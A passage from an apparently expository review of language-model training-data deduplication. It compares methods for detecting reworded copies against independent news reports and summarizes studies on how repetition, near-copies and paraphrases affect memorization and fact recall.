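| 0.96–0.98 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
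| 0.92–0.94 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

The last column comes from a voting rule that replaces the single threshold. Each match gives a document 2 to 8 points, with more for higher similarity, and the program deletes a document only if its total exceeds 10. One match is never enough, so if a text has a single reworded copy and no other close neighbours, both stay in the corpus. Four matches between 0.92 and 0.94 add up to 12 points, enough for deletion. An event that many reporters cover independently could easily produce four such matches.

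In a comparison with 3-billion-parameter models, leaving out the semantic step worsened benchmark results. But the step also lowered the share of science, engineering and mathematics documents from 25.1% to 19.5%. Some of the removed documents were probably calculators and other templates, and some may have been distinct documents that share technical vocabulary. Li, Zhou and colleagues had designed the voting rule to protect documents of this second kind.

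A threshold's effect also depends on corpus size. Kazdan and colleagues embedded 192 million educational web pages with the same embedding model and drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million pages. A document's nearest neighbour gets closer as a collection grows, but in the largest samples the similarity between nearest neighbours rose faster than a simple geometric model predicted. A threshold tuned on a small sample would therefore delete a larger share of the full corpus.

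### Rewrites and independent reports in the news

Testing whether similarity can separate copying from corroboration requires examples of both, which Metales and colleagues collected for news. They began with the survey mentioned earlier, in which MinHash matched 18.9% of articles from 6,877 outlets to a near-copy at another outlet. The copied articles formed 12,243 groups, of which about 62% involved two outlets and 165 involved more than ten. Raising the required word overlap from 0.5 to 0.7 only lowered the share of copied articles from 19.9% to 17.4%, so the estimate doesn't depend much on the exact threshold.

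This count leaves out reworded copies. The detector missed all 600 rewrites that three language models (phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) produced.

To find independent reports, the researchers selected 250 pairs of articles from different outlets that had similar headlines, appeared within a day of each other and shared little wording. Two of the researchers labelled the pairs without seeing any similarity scores and agreed on 225. Of these, 100 were independent reports of the same event, 40 concerned different events and 22 were unclear. In the other 63, both articles drew on a common source, such as an agency story or a press release. So more than a quarter of the pairs had a common source despite sharing little wording.

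They then scored the phi4 rewrites and the independent reports with several measures of similarity. The table gives each measure's AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen rewrite scores higher than a randomly chosen independent report. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The middle column shows the share of rewrites caught at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of a separate, automatically selected set of comparison articles.

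| Measure | AUC, phi4 rewrites | phi4 rewrites caught | AUC, articles from a shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared five-word runs | 0.92 | 6% | 0.90 |
| Shared words, weighted by rarity (TF-IDF) | 0.98 | 64% | 0.80 |
| Small embedding model (MiniLM) | 0.87 | 50% | 0.61–0.76 |
| Larger embedding model (GTE-large) | 0.94 | 75% | 0.61–0.76 |
| Gemini embedding model | 0.97 | 61% | 0.61–0.76 |
| New names, figures and quotations | 0.98 | 91% | 0.61–0.63 |

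The range 0.61–0.76 covers all the embedding models and two related systems. Better models clearly help with machine rewrites. However, the small model in the table, which *ManufactuBERT* used for semantic deduplication, did worse than counting words. Word overlap was better than every embedding model at telling independent reports from articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because many of those articles keep long passages of the source.

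### What a single threshold does

Independent reports score nearly as similar to the original article as rewrites do, because they cover the same people, place and event. For 11 confirmed independent reports, the median cosine similarity to the original was between 0.84 and 0.94, depending on the embedding model. For rewrites, it was between 0.89 and 0.98.

Suppose an embedding model gives the reworded Velm Bridge story a similarity of 0.90 to the agency's item, and the diver's report 0.92 because it also mentions cracks, piers and the Velm Bridge by name. Any threshold low enough to delete the rewording would also delete the diver's report. A threshold of 0.95 would keep both, so the agency's claim would still appear twice. A threshold of 0.88 would delete both, and the corroboration would be lost. A threshold of 0.91 would delete the independent report and keep the copy.

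Most real pairs are easier than this, which is why the AUCs in the table are well above 0.5. But any single threshold still produces many errors. With the larger embedding model, the threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the comparison articles still missed a quarter of the rewrites. The error rate for independent reports of the same event is probably higher than 5%, because 21 of the 40 comparison articles that Metales and colleagues checked by hand were about a different event. Lowering the threshold to catch the remaining rewrites would delete more of the independent reports.

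How much this matters depends on the developer's purpose. A developer who wants to save compute may not mind losing a second article about the same cracks, but if the corpus is meant to reflect how many sources support a claim, deleting the diver's report is as serious an error as keeping the rewording.

### Looking for new names and figures

Metales and colleagues also tried a measure designed for this problem. A rewrite usually keeps the names, dates and numbers of the original, whereas a reporter who gathers information separately tends to add new ones. Their test extracts the set *E* of names, dates, figures and quotations from each article. For a later report *r* and an earlier one *o*, it computes

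$$N(r \mid o) = \frac{|E(r) \setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|}$$

which is the share of the later report's items that are missing from the earlier one. A report with a score below 0.4 counts as a copy. If the software extracts "Velm Bridge", "Courier" and "two" from the diver's report, the last two are new. The score is then 0.67, and the report counts as independent.

In full articles, the median score was 0.21 for phi4's rewrites and 0.68 for the 100 independent reports. The AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for each of the three rewriting models. Counting only shared names and figures worked equally well, so including quotations did not improve the results. The next table shows results at different thresholds, including for rewrites in which phi4 was told to add plausible invented details.

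| Threshold | phi4 rewrites caught | Rewrites with invented details caught | Articles from a shared source caught | Independent reports wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 15% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 47% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 91% | 74% | 17% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 86% | 30% | 5% |

A single threshold works well here for machine rewrites but mostly fails for copying by journalists. Only 11 of the 63 articles from a shared source scored below 0.4, because someone who rewrites a press release often adds new names and figures. The results for machine rewrites also depend on the models being told to keep every name and number. The rewording of the bridge story changes "Velm Bridge" to "the Velm crossing" and "Monday" to "the start of the week". The test requires exact matches, so it would treat both as new and miss the copy.

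Another approach tests dependence more directly, by asking whether a possible source makes a text easier to predict. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, have a language model compute the probability of a text *P* twice, once alone and once after reading the candidate source *S*. The gain is

$$D(P \leftarrow S) = \log p(P \mid S) - \log p(P)$$

On scientific texts, the average gain per token identified 97% of reworked copies and wrongly flagged 20% of other pairs. An embedding model identified a similar share of the copies but wrongly flagged 66% of the other pairs.

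News was harder. The average gain flagged 63% of article pairs about the same event, since any article on the event helps to predict the names and facts in another. A classifier that also considered how the gain was spread over the tokens flagged only 2 of 1,600 pairs. Guo and colleagues treated all these pairs as independent, but they didn't know which articles shared a source. If the news pairs that Metales and colleagues labelled are typical, many did share one, so the classifier's near-zero rate may mean that it misses most copying by journalists. The method also has to run a language model on each pair, so it is practical only for pairs that a faster method has already selected.

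### Denials, translations and partly copied documents

All of these methods can classify a denial as a copy. The city's denial contains no names or dates except the Velm Bridge and Monday, so its novelty score is 0 and the test counts it as a copy of the agency's item. Metales and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish "the minister confirmed" from "the minister denied". *Attributable by Construction* (2026), which describes a multi-document summarization system, notes a similar weakness in embeddings, where "30 killed" and "47 killed" lie close together. As with MinHash, a program that treats a report and its denial as duplicates may keep either one.

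Translations cause the opposite problem for the novelty test. "Lundi" doesn't match "Monday", so a French copy seems to contain new information. An embedding model trained on several languages could place the two texts close together, but the detection experiments above used almost entirely English text. This problem rarely arises in English corpora, because developers remove other languages first. CuraWeb, for example, keeps only pages that a classifier recognizes as English. In a multilingual corpus, copies of one agency's story could remain in dozens of languages.

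Many documents also combine copied and original material. A local paper may print an agency's report under an opening written by its own staff. Metales and colleagues found slightly more copying (20.0% instead of 18.9%) when they compared the ends of articles as well as the beginnings, partly for this reason. SemDeDup represents each document with one vector. If an article has two reworded paragraphs about the bridge and eight original ones about the city's budget, its vector mostly reflects the budget, so the copied claim stays in the corpus. A threshold loose enough to catch the article would delete the original paragraphs too. Wang and colleagues avoid that loss by removing repeated segments within documents, but this misses reworded paragraphs because they don't repeat the earlier text word for word.

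### Deduplicating claims instead of documents

An article can contain both copied sentences and independent reporting, which suggests deduplicating claims instead of deciding whether to keep each text as a whole. Claim-level deduplication splits texts into single statements and groups those that mean the same thing. The training pipelines described so far all delete documents or passages, and most work on claims comes from fact-checking, summarization and the study of social media.

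Extracting claims from a large corpus is already possible. *AFCS* (2026) reports extracting 312.7 million facts from about 6.7 million encyclopedia articles to generate new training text. In a check of 500 articles, the system found 87.6% of the facts, and 94.1% of the facts it extracted were correct. At that accuracy, about 18 million of the 312.7 million would be wrong. At the same average of 47 facts per document, the 9.8 billion web documents left in Dolma 3 after MinHash would yield about 460 billion statements, and web pages are much less orderly than encyclopedia articles.

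Grouping the statements raises the threshold problem again on a smaller scale. *DecomposeRL* (2026) describes removing repeated claims from training data for a fact-checking model. MinHash missed the paraphrases, so a second pass deleted every claim with a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 to an earlier one. That threshold is very loose if statements with different death tolls have similar embeddings. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) relied on people to correct such errors. Clustering the claims in tweets about United States elections gave 9,332 groups. After dropping rare claims, reviewers split, merged and relabelled the rest by hand, which left 594 distinct claims.

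A check for logical agreement can replace some of this manual work. In *Attributable by Construction*, a second model confirms each merge by testing whether the two statements imply each other. Without the check, the share of merged pairs that belonged together fell from 90% to 71%. The system also searches for contradictions and links the conflicting claims instead of deleting one. It handles denials better than any of the document-level methods, but it requires running another model on a very large number of pairs.

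These systems also offer an alternative to deletion. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a medical research summarizer that merges repeated claims into one and lists the papers they came from. A claim from five papers counts as stronger than a claim from one. A developer could use such a list to decide how often a claim should occur in training, without discarding the diver's report.

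But a list of publications can include several texts from the same source. For the cracks in the piers, it would contain six texts from only two sources. Metales and colleagues suggest using the evidence that journalists use to recognize a common source: agency credits, the ownership of outlets, publication times, and shared errors or quotations. Much of this information is outside the article's main text, and developers often discard it when they extract plain text from web pages.

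## How much does deduplication reduce memorization?

Lee and colleagues tested this directly in 2021 by training three language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4: the published corpus, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. The table shows the share of each model's unprompted output that was copied from the training data in runs of at least 50 tokens.

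| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| C4 as published | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Without near-duplicate documents | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Without repeated passages | 0.14% | 0.17% |

After one pass through the training data, the models trained on deduplicated data copied 10 to 14 times less than the model trained on the published corpus, and after two passes, 6 to 9 times less. Removing near-duplicates deleted only about 3% of C4's documents, so most of the copying probably came from a small, heavily repeated part of the corpus. Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting new text.

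Deduplication helped less when the researchers prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of a document. If the document had near-duplicates in C4, the model trained on the published corpus gave a nearly exact continuation more than 40% of the time. The other two models also continued such documents correctly more often than unique ones, even though they had trained on data without the duplicates.

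### Copying rises faster than the number of copies

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) measured how the number of times a sequence occurs in the training data affects how often a model generates it. They generated large amounts of text from existing models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, then counted how often each 100-character sequence from the training data occurred in that data and in the generated text.

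On average, the models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. A model that drew passages at random from its training data would generate it only ten times as often. The difference is probably this large because small increases in the probability of each token compound. A sequence of 100 characters has roughly 25 tokens, so making each token 32% more probable makes the whole sequence about 1,000 times as probable.

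The curve was similarly steep across model sizes, sequence lengths and ways of choosing the next token. Doubling the number of passes over the training data roughly tripled how much the model copied from it, whether a sequence appeared in the data a few times or many.

Kandpal and colleagues also generated a million texts from each of two models that Lee and colleagues had trained. The model trained on the published C4 reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its data. The model trained without repeated passages reproduced 68,090, about 21 times fewer.

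They then ran three membership tests, which use a model's predictions to judge whether a text was in its training data. For sequences that occurred only once, all three tests did little better than guessing. Deduplication lowered the AUC of one test from 0.76 to 0.67 and of another from 0.86 to 0.68. The AUC of the third test, which compares the model's predictions with those of another model, barely changed (0.88 before, 0.87 after). Deduplication made copying much rarer, but the copying that remained was still fairly easy to recognize.

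### Why some memorization survives deduplication

Text that appears many times in a training set can also be easy to predict without having been seen, such as a list of numbers. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) controlled for this in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They prompted GPT-Neo models, which were trained on an 825-gigabyte corpus called the Pile, with the start of training sequences and checked whether each model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. They gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of GPT-Neo's success came from having seen the text.

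The share of sequences that GPT-Neo could complete rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of copies. Each tenfold increase in model parameters added 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also raised the share, with the largest model completing 33% of the test sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. These percentages describe a sample chosen to contain many repeated sequences. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile as a whole.

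They then gave the same kind of test to the three C4 models. Of the sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, the model trained on the published version completed 3.6% and the model trained without repeated passages 1.2%. Deduplication reduced memorization of sequences with up to about 100 copies but made no difference beyond that.

They suggest that deduplication had missed some copies. Deleting identical 50-token passages leaves near-copies behind, and text with hundreds of exact copies is likely to have many near-copies too. Some of the text may also have been easy to predict. In one group of C4 sequences with 138 to 158 copies, most were mainly blank space.

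Deduplication reduced memorization threefold in this test, compared with tenfold or more when the models wrote without a prompt. To copy a passage without a prompt, a model has to begin it and then continue it correctly. Deduplication may make a model much less likely to begin a passage but have a smaller effect on its ability to finish one. All these estimates come from one experiment with the same three models, so they are not independent evidence.

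OPT, another family of models, provides less direct evidence. Its developers deduplicated a corpus that overlapped heavily with the Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorized a smaller share of the Pile than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million. But the developers had also added and removed sources, so Carlini and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference was due to deduplication.

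Another limit appears when researchers ask how much a model depends on a single document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compared models trained with and without each document. For a document *x*, they defined its counterfactual memorization as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \text{accuracy on } x \text{ if trained with } x \;-\; \text{accuracy on } x \text{ if trained without } x$$

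where accuracy is the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly. To estimate this, they trained 400 small models for each corpus, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Every document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300.

Templated pages with many near-copies generally scored low. Two near-identical articles about stock options scored about 0.036, because a model trained without one of them had usually been trained on others like it. Tables, text in capital letters and text that mixed languages scored highest, at around 0.6. News reports about particular events often came next, and one about a suspended student scored 0.28.

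By this measure, deduplication does little to reduce memorization, because the highest-scoring documents are unusual. It could even raise a page's score by deleting the near-copies that made the page predictable. Deduplication is therefore weak protection for someone whose private details appear in one distinctive document. However, Zhang and colleagues trained each model for 60 passes over its data, far more than is usual for a large corpus, so their scores probably overstate how much a large model learns from one document.

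### Near-copies count, but mostly for their shared words

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested whether near-copies help a model memorize the original wording. They used a language model to write 100 passages of 100 tokens each, then made nine altered copies of each passage by replacing *R* tokens in each copy. They inserted each original and its nine altered copies into one of 100 public-domain books. They then trained CroissantLLM, an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model, on the books for one pass and measured how well a membership test distinguished the originals from 100 similar passages the model had not seen.

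The AUC was 0.90 with ten exact copies and 0.59 with a single copy. When nine of the ten copies each had 4 tokens changed, it was 0.87, and with 32 tokens changed it was 0.68. The model had therefore combined fragments from different versions, which Shilov and colleagues call mosaic memory.

Exact deduplication can miss a copy that has only a few changed tokens. If each quarter of a 100-token passage has one changed token, no unchanged run reaches 50 tokens, so a suffix array with a 50-token minimum finds no match.

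A later version of the work covers four more models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and introduces a clearer measure. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, calculate how much a near-copy contributes compared with an exact copy:

$$\rho = \frac{\nu - 1}{n - 1}$$

Here *n* is the total number of copies, including the original, and *ν* is the number of exact copies that would produce the same AUC. In one run with 10 tokens replaced, ten copies had the same effect as 6.36 exact ones. So *ρ* was 5.36/9, or 0.60, meaning each near-copy contributed 60% as much as an exact copy.

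The next table gives average results for GPT-Neo 1.3B. In some tests, another model chose replacement words that fitted the sentence, while in others the replacements were random. Three language models wrote the paraphrases, rewriting the passages freely.

| Change to the passage | Original tokens kept, out of 100 | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced with fitting words | 90 | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random words | 90 | 0.54 |
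| 25 tokens replaced with fitting words | 75 | 0.40 |
| 50 tokens replaced with fitting words | 50 | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 73 | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 56 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 37 | 0.13 |

The paraphrases contributed about as much as you would expect from their shared words alone. GPT-4o's paraphrases kept 73 tokens on average and had slightly less effect than a passage with 25 tokens replaced. Preserving the meaning had a small additional effect, since passages with replacements that fit the context contributed more than those with random ones. But replacing 15 tokens with random words, which badly damages the meaning, still gave a *ρ* of 0.43, higher than any of the paraphrases. Word order also mattered, as *ρ* fell to about 0.53 when the researchers moved blocks of text until 10% of the token pairs had changed order.

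Imperial College London's public summary, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, says that modified or reworded text can contribute nearly as much to memorization as exact copies. This is much more accurate for passages with a few changed words than for the paraphrases, which contributed between 13% and 34% as much as exact copies.

A thorough rewording of the Velm Bridge story would probably contribute even less to memorization, because Frias's faithful rewrites kept far fewer of the original words than even the loosest paraphrases here. So paraphrase-level deduplication would add little protection against verbatim memorization beyond a stricter search for near-copies. But the test only measures how well a model remembers the original wording, and a paraphrase that barely strengthens that memory could still teach the model that the bridge has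 cracks.

These experiments further trained existing small models instead of training new ones from scratch, and Shilov and colleagues caution that this may have affected how much meaning mattered. The copies were also unusually concentrated. Ten copies in 8.8 million tokens is the same rate as about 17 million copies in a corpus the size of FineWeb.

To see how common near-copies are, they searched SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose developers had already removed near-duplicate documents. They chose 100 sequences that each still occurred about 1,000 times and looked for similar ones in 5% of the corpus. From this sample, they estimated that each sequence had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits in the full corpus. Each of these near-copies adds at least 0.6 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, so together they would add more than the 1,000 exact copies. Many came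 from templates, such as Wikipedia articles about French communes that differ only in the name and a few details.

Deleting exact 50-token repeats would still leave about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits of each sequence. This fits Carlini and colleagues' suggestion that missed copies explain why deduplication didn't reduce memorization of the most repeated text. But the 100 sequences were chosen because they had many exact copies, so a typical passage would have far fewer near-copies.

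### Corpus size and timing

Most of the curves above come from text that was already repeated on the web, so passages with more copies may also differ in other ways. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by assigning the number of copies at random. They inserted book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts into DCLM-Baseline between 0 and 256 times each, then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch. The insertions made up at most 0.08% of the training data.

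The table shows how well a simple membership test based on the model's loss distinguished inserted texts from similar texts the model had never seen. Loss is lower when the model assigns a text a higher probability. The results are AUCs for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies | Passages from little-known books | Biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
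| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The test found almost no trace of texts that appeared once in the training data, but it almost always detected those that appeared 64 times. Because the number of copies was assigned at random, this is strong evidence that repetition itself causes memorization.

The effect also depended on the size of the corpus. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts, with the same numbers of copies, into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. On nearly every test, the model trained on the larger set memorized less for a given number of copies, an effect they call dilution. But larger models memorized more, so developers who enlarge the model and the corpus together could lose some of the benefit.

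Memorization also depended on when the models saw the texts. In six further runs, all with 1-billion-parameter models, the texts appeared only during certain parts of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they all came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model that saw the copies throughout training. Earlier versions of the models showed that the models had learned the early texts and then forgotten them.

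Deduplication may work partly because models forget. When only one copy of a passage is left, the model sees it once and then trains on other text, unless the passage comes near the end of training. Extra copies reinforce what the model learned from the first. Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training and using larger corpora, in addition to deduplication.

Their results also suggest that deliberately repeating text at most about four to seven times, as in *Olmo 3*, has a modest effect on verbatim memorization. In the table above, four copies were only slightly easier to detect than one, although a larger model could remember more.

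The answer also depends on how memorization is tested. For one group of Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a measurably lower loss after 4 copies, but exact reproduction only began to increase at 16. The team also trained models on paraphrased biographies, and these models could still supply personal details, so a model can learn a text's content without memorizing one wording.

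### Why one study found little effect below 1,000 copies

Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, reached a seemingly different result with OLMo-2, an earlier model family from the developers of Olmo 3. OLMo-2's training data is public and searchable, so he could count exactly how often a sentence occurred in it. He chose sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six famous novels and changed one word in some of them to make versions that did not occur in the data.

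The models' loss was typically about 0.4 per token lower on the original sentences than on the reworded versions, so the original's tokens were about 1.5 times as probable on average. If memorization caused this gap, it should have been larger for sentences with more copies. But for the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, it stayed about the same from 1 copy to 999. Nik Khah concludes that the gap arose mostly because the original wording fitted better. With 13 billion parameters, the gap rose from 0.33 for sentences with fewer than 10 copies to 0.57 for those with 100 to 999, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

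He also compared OLMo-2 with Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. For 747 sentences, he checked whether the family that had seen a sentence more often also gave it a lower loss. Comparing both families on the same sentence mostly controls for some sentences being easier to predict than others. The correlation was in the expected direction but tiny, at −0.08 for models with about 7 billion parameters and −0.07 for those with about 13 billion. Differences in exposure explained less than 1% of the variation.

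The gap was larger for twelve famous lines, such as the openings of novels, which had a median of 1,192 copies. It also grew with model size, from 0.55 at 1 billion parameters to 0.93 at 13 billion. Twelve lines is a small sample, and the number of copies may not be the only cause, because people also quote and discuss famous lines in many other texts.

These findings look hard to reconcile with the earlier curves. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model completed 54% of the sequences that had 100 copies in its training data. In *Hubble*, 64 copies were enough for almost perfect detection.

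Some of the difference comes from the tests. Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-Neo 150 tokens of context for that result, enough to identify a particular passage. Nik Khah presented a short sentence alone, which gives the model much less context. A model that has memorized a whole page may show little sign of it when tested on one sentence from the middle.

The copy counts probably matter just as much. Nik Khah's method counts only exact matches, so an edition of *Moby Dick* with different quotation marks or line breaks may add nothing to a sentence's count. Yet by Shilov and colleagues' measure, a near-copy with one changed token in 100 contributes about 0.90 as much to memorization as an exact copy. A sentence with a count of 1 may have appeared in dozens of slightly different editions. Its exposure could then differ from that of a sentence with a count of 500 by much less than 500-fold,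 which would flatten the curve. *Hubble* largely avoids this problem because it removed matching documents from the corpus before inserting its copies.

Dilution could also weaken the effect in OLMo-2, which trained on far more text than GPT-Neo. But it can't be the main explanation, because Pythia trained on the same corpus as GPT-Neo and its losses also had little relation to the counts.

The older curves and the new study therefore agree more than they seem to. Both show little trace of text that appears once and much stronger traces of heavily repeated text. The number of copies at which memorization begins depends on the length of the text, the size of the model and corpus, the timing of the copies, and how many near-copies the count misses.

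### Memorization in deployed models

Deployed models can still reproduce some of their training text. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes a 127-page exhibit from the case in which GPT-4 reproduced large parts of the newspaper's articles. The exhibit doesn't show how common memorization is, and newer models may behave differently.

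Outside researchers cannot draw curves like those above for most commercial models, because the companies don't publish their training data. The open experiments suggest that models are most likely to memorize text with many copies or near-copies, such as licences, famous quotations and widely reprinted articles. A page that appears once in a corpus of trillions of tokens is much less likely to be reproduced word for word. Leading models are much larger than the ones in these experiments, which should increase memorization, but their corpora are also much larger, which should reduce it. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

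A developer could delete every exact copy of an article from the training data and still have a model that reproduces parts of it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, a 2025 conference paper, warns against using shared runs of words to decide whether a text was in the training data, because a model may complete a text exactly even when a search for such runs finds no match.

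## Do models recall facts better from exact copies or from paraphrases?

Paraphrases add little to a model's memory of the original wording, but they could still teach it the facts, because a question about a fact may share almost no wording with the text that contained it. In controlled experiments, models recalled facts better from exact copies when the question repeated much of the training text, and better from paraphrases, sometimes by a very wide margin, when the question gave only a name.

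### Invented biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They wrote a six-sentence biography for each person from templates, with about 50 templates for each sentence. They trained a small model from scratch on these biographies alone, going through them 540 times. Next, they fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a narrower task) to answer questions about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" Finally, they asked it the same questions about the other half.

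The model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Varying the biographies solved this problem, whereas using larger models or training for longer did not.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
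| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

The training settings were the same each time, so the improvement came from the variety. Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. With five varied biographies, it was almost always right as soon as the model had processed the person's name.

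When a biography's text never changes, the employer always follows the same birth date, city, university and field of study. The model can predict the employer from that combination without linking the employer to the person, so it lacks the cues it depends on when a question gives only the name. Shuffling the sentences makes those cues unreliable, and only the name still comes first every time. The results for birth dates support this explanation. The birth date always came straight after the name in the unvaried biographies, and the model got it right 33% of the time, much more often than the other details.

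The 9.7% figure probably exaggerates the problem for real models, because web text contains many questions and answers. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into the main training data instead of keeping them for fine-tuning, the model answered 86.6% of the test questions from a single biography per person. In another test, giving some people several biographies also improved recall for people with only one, so restating common facts may help a model recall rare ones.

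These models were small and never saw ordinary text. *How do language models learn facts?* defends experiments on such biographies, citing earlier evidence that small models trained on them store facts much as large models do. A test on an existing model with 4 billion parameters gave similar results. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), fine-tuning on one repeated statement could teach the model to recite a fact without teaching it to use the fact flexibly. Training for 192 steps instead of 24 didn't improve its answers to questions that required applying the fact or combining it with others. Spreading the 192 steps across 24 different prompts narrowed the gap.

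### Ten exposures during ordinary training

Chang, Park and colleagues tested exact copies and paraphrases under more realistic conditions in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They wrote 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They then resumed training OLMo, an open model, from several points in its original run and added the passages to its usual data. They repeated 40 passages word for word ten times each, presented 40 in ten different wordings each, and included 40 only once. Repeated exposures were 100 training steps apart, and each step covered about 4 million tokens. After the last exposure, they continued training on ordinary text to measure forgetting.

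At each step, they measured the log-probability of the correct final words in original sentences, reworded ones and ones that required combining facts. Two quantities describe how it changed:

- **Effectivity** is the immediate gain from one exposure. It is the rise in log-probability from just before the exposure to the highest point in the next 50 steps.
- **Retainability** is the share of the total gain that remains later. If the log-probability starts at −10, peaks at −6 after the last exposure and falls back to −7, the model has kept three of the four points it gained, or 75%.

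Exact copies gave the larger immediate gain on all three kinds of sentence, including the reworded ones, but the model also forgot them faster. Retainability fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. The slope, called the decay constant, gives the share of the original gain that the model loses with each tenfold increase in steps.

For the 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on about 170 billion tokens, the decay constant for the original sentences was 0.26 after exact copies and 0.20 after paraphrases. For reworded sentences, it was 0.24 and 0.20. Exact copies produced a larger initial gain but faster forgetting, so by the end of the measurements both methods had raised the log-probabilities by similar amounts.

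Chang and colleagues suggest that deduplication improves models partly because models trained on repeated text lose the ability to use facts in new wording faster. Exact copies also strengthen a model's recall of the original wording more than of other wordings, which could make the model more likely to recite a passage than to use its content.

But the difference in forgetting did not appear consistently across their experiments. The table shows the decay constants for more of these experiments. Batch size is the number of text sequences the model processes in each training step.

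| Model size and prior training | Batch size | Original sentences: copies / paraphrases | Reworded sentences: copies / paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, 170 billion tokens | 2,048 | 0.26 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.20 |
| 7 billion, 500 billion tokens | 2,048 | 0.25 / 0.21 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| 7 billion, 1.5 trillion tokens | 2,048 | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.21 / 0.21 |
| 1 billion, 500 billion tokens | 2,048 | 0.24 / 0.26 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
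| 1 billion, 1.5 trillion tokens | 2,048 | 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.20 / 0.19 |
| 7 billion, 170 billion tokens | 128 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.24 / 0.25 |
| 7 billion, 500 billion tokens | 128 | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.29 / 0.32 |
| 7 billion, 1.5 trillion tokens | 128 | 0.30 / 0.29 | 0.29 / 0.30 |

The advantage of paraphrases is clearest in the first two rows. It mostly disappears with the smaller batch size, and the smaller model at 500 billion tokens forgot paraphrased facts faster than copied ones. Each group also used different passages, which may explain some of the gaps.

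A bigger problem with applying this result to deduplication is that the experiment compared ten copies with ten paraphrases, whereas a developer who deduplicates a corpus keeps one copy and replaces the other nine with unrelated text. According to Chang and colleagues, models learn a fact gradually, gaining a little from each exposure. Nine fewer exposures should therefore weaken the model's recall of that fact, though it may learn other facts from the new text. So the experiment is better evidence for replacing copies with paraphrases than for deleting copies, and paraphrase-level deduplication would delete the paraphrases too.

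### Paraphrased biographies and test questions in Hubble

In *Hubble*, the experiment that assigned the number of copies at random, Wei and colleagues also trained two models using paraphrases of the invented biographies and some of the test questions. The models had 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. GPT-4.1-mini wrote a separate paraphrase to replace each exact copy, so a biography with 64 copies in the main experiment had 64 paraphrases in this one. A program checked that every paraphrased biography kept all the personal details.

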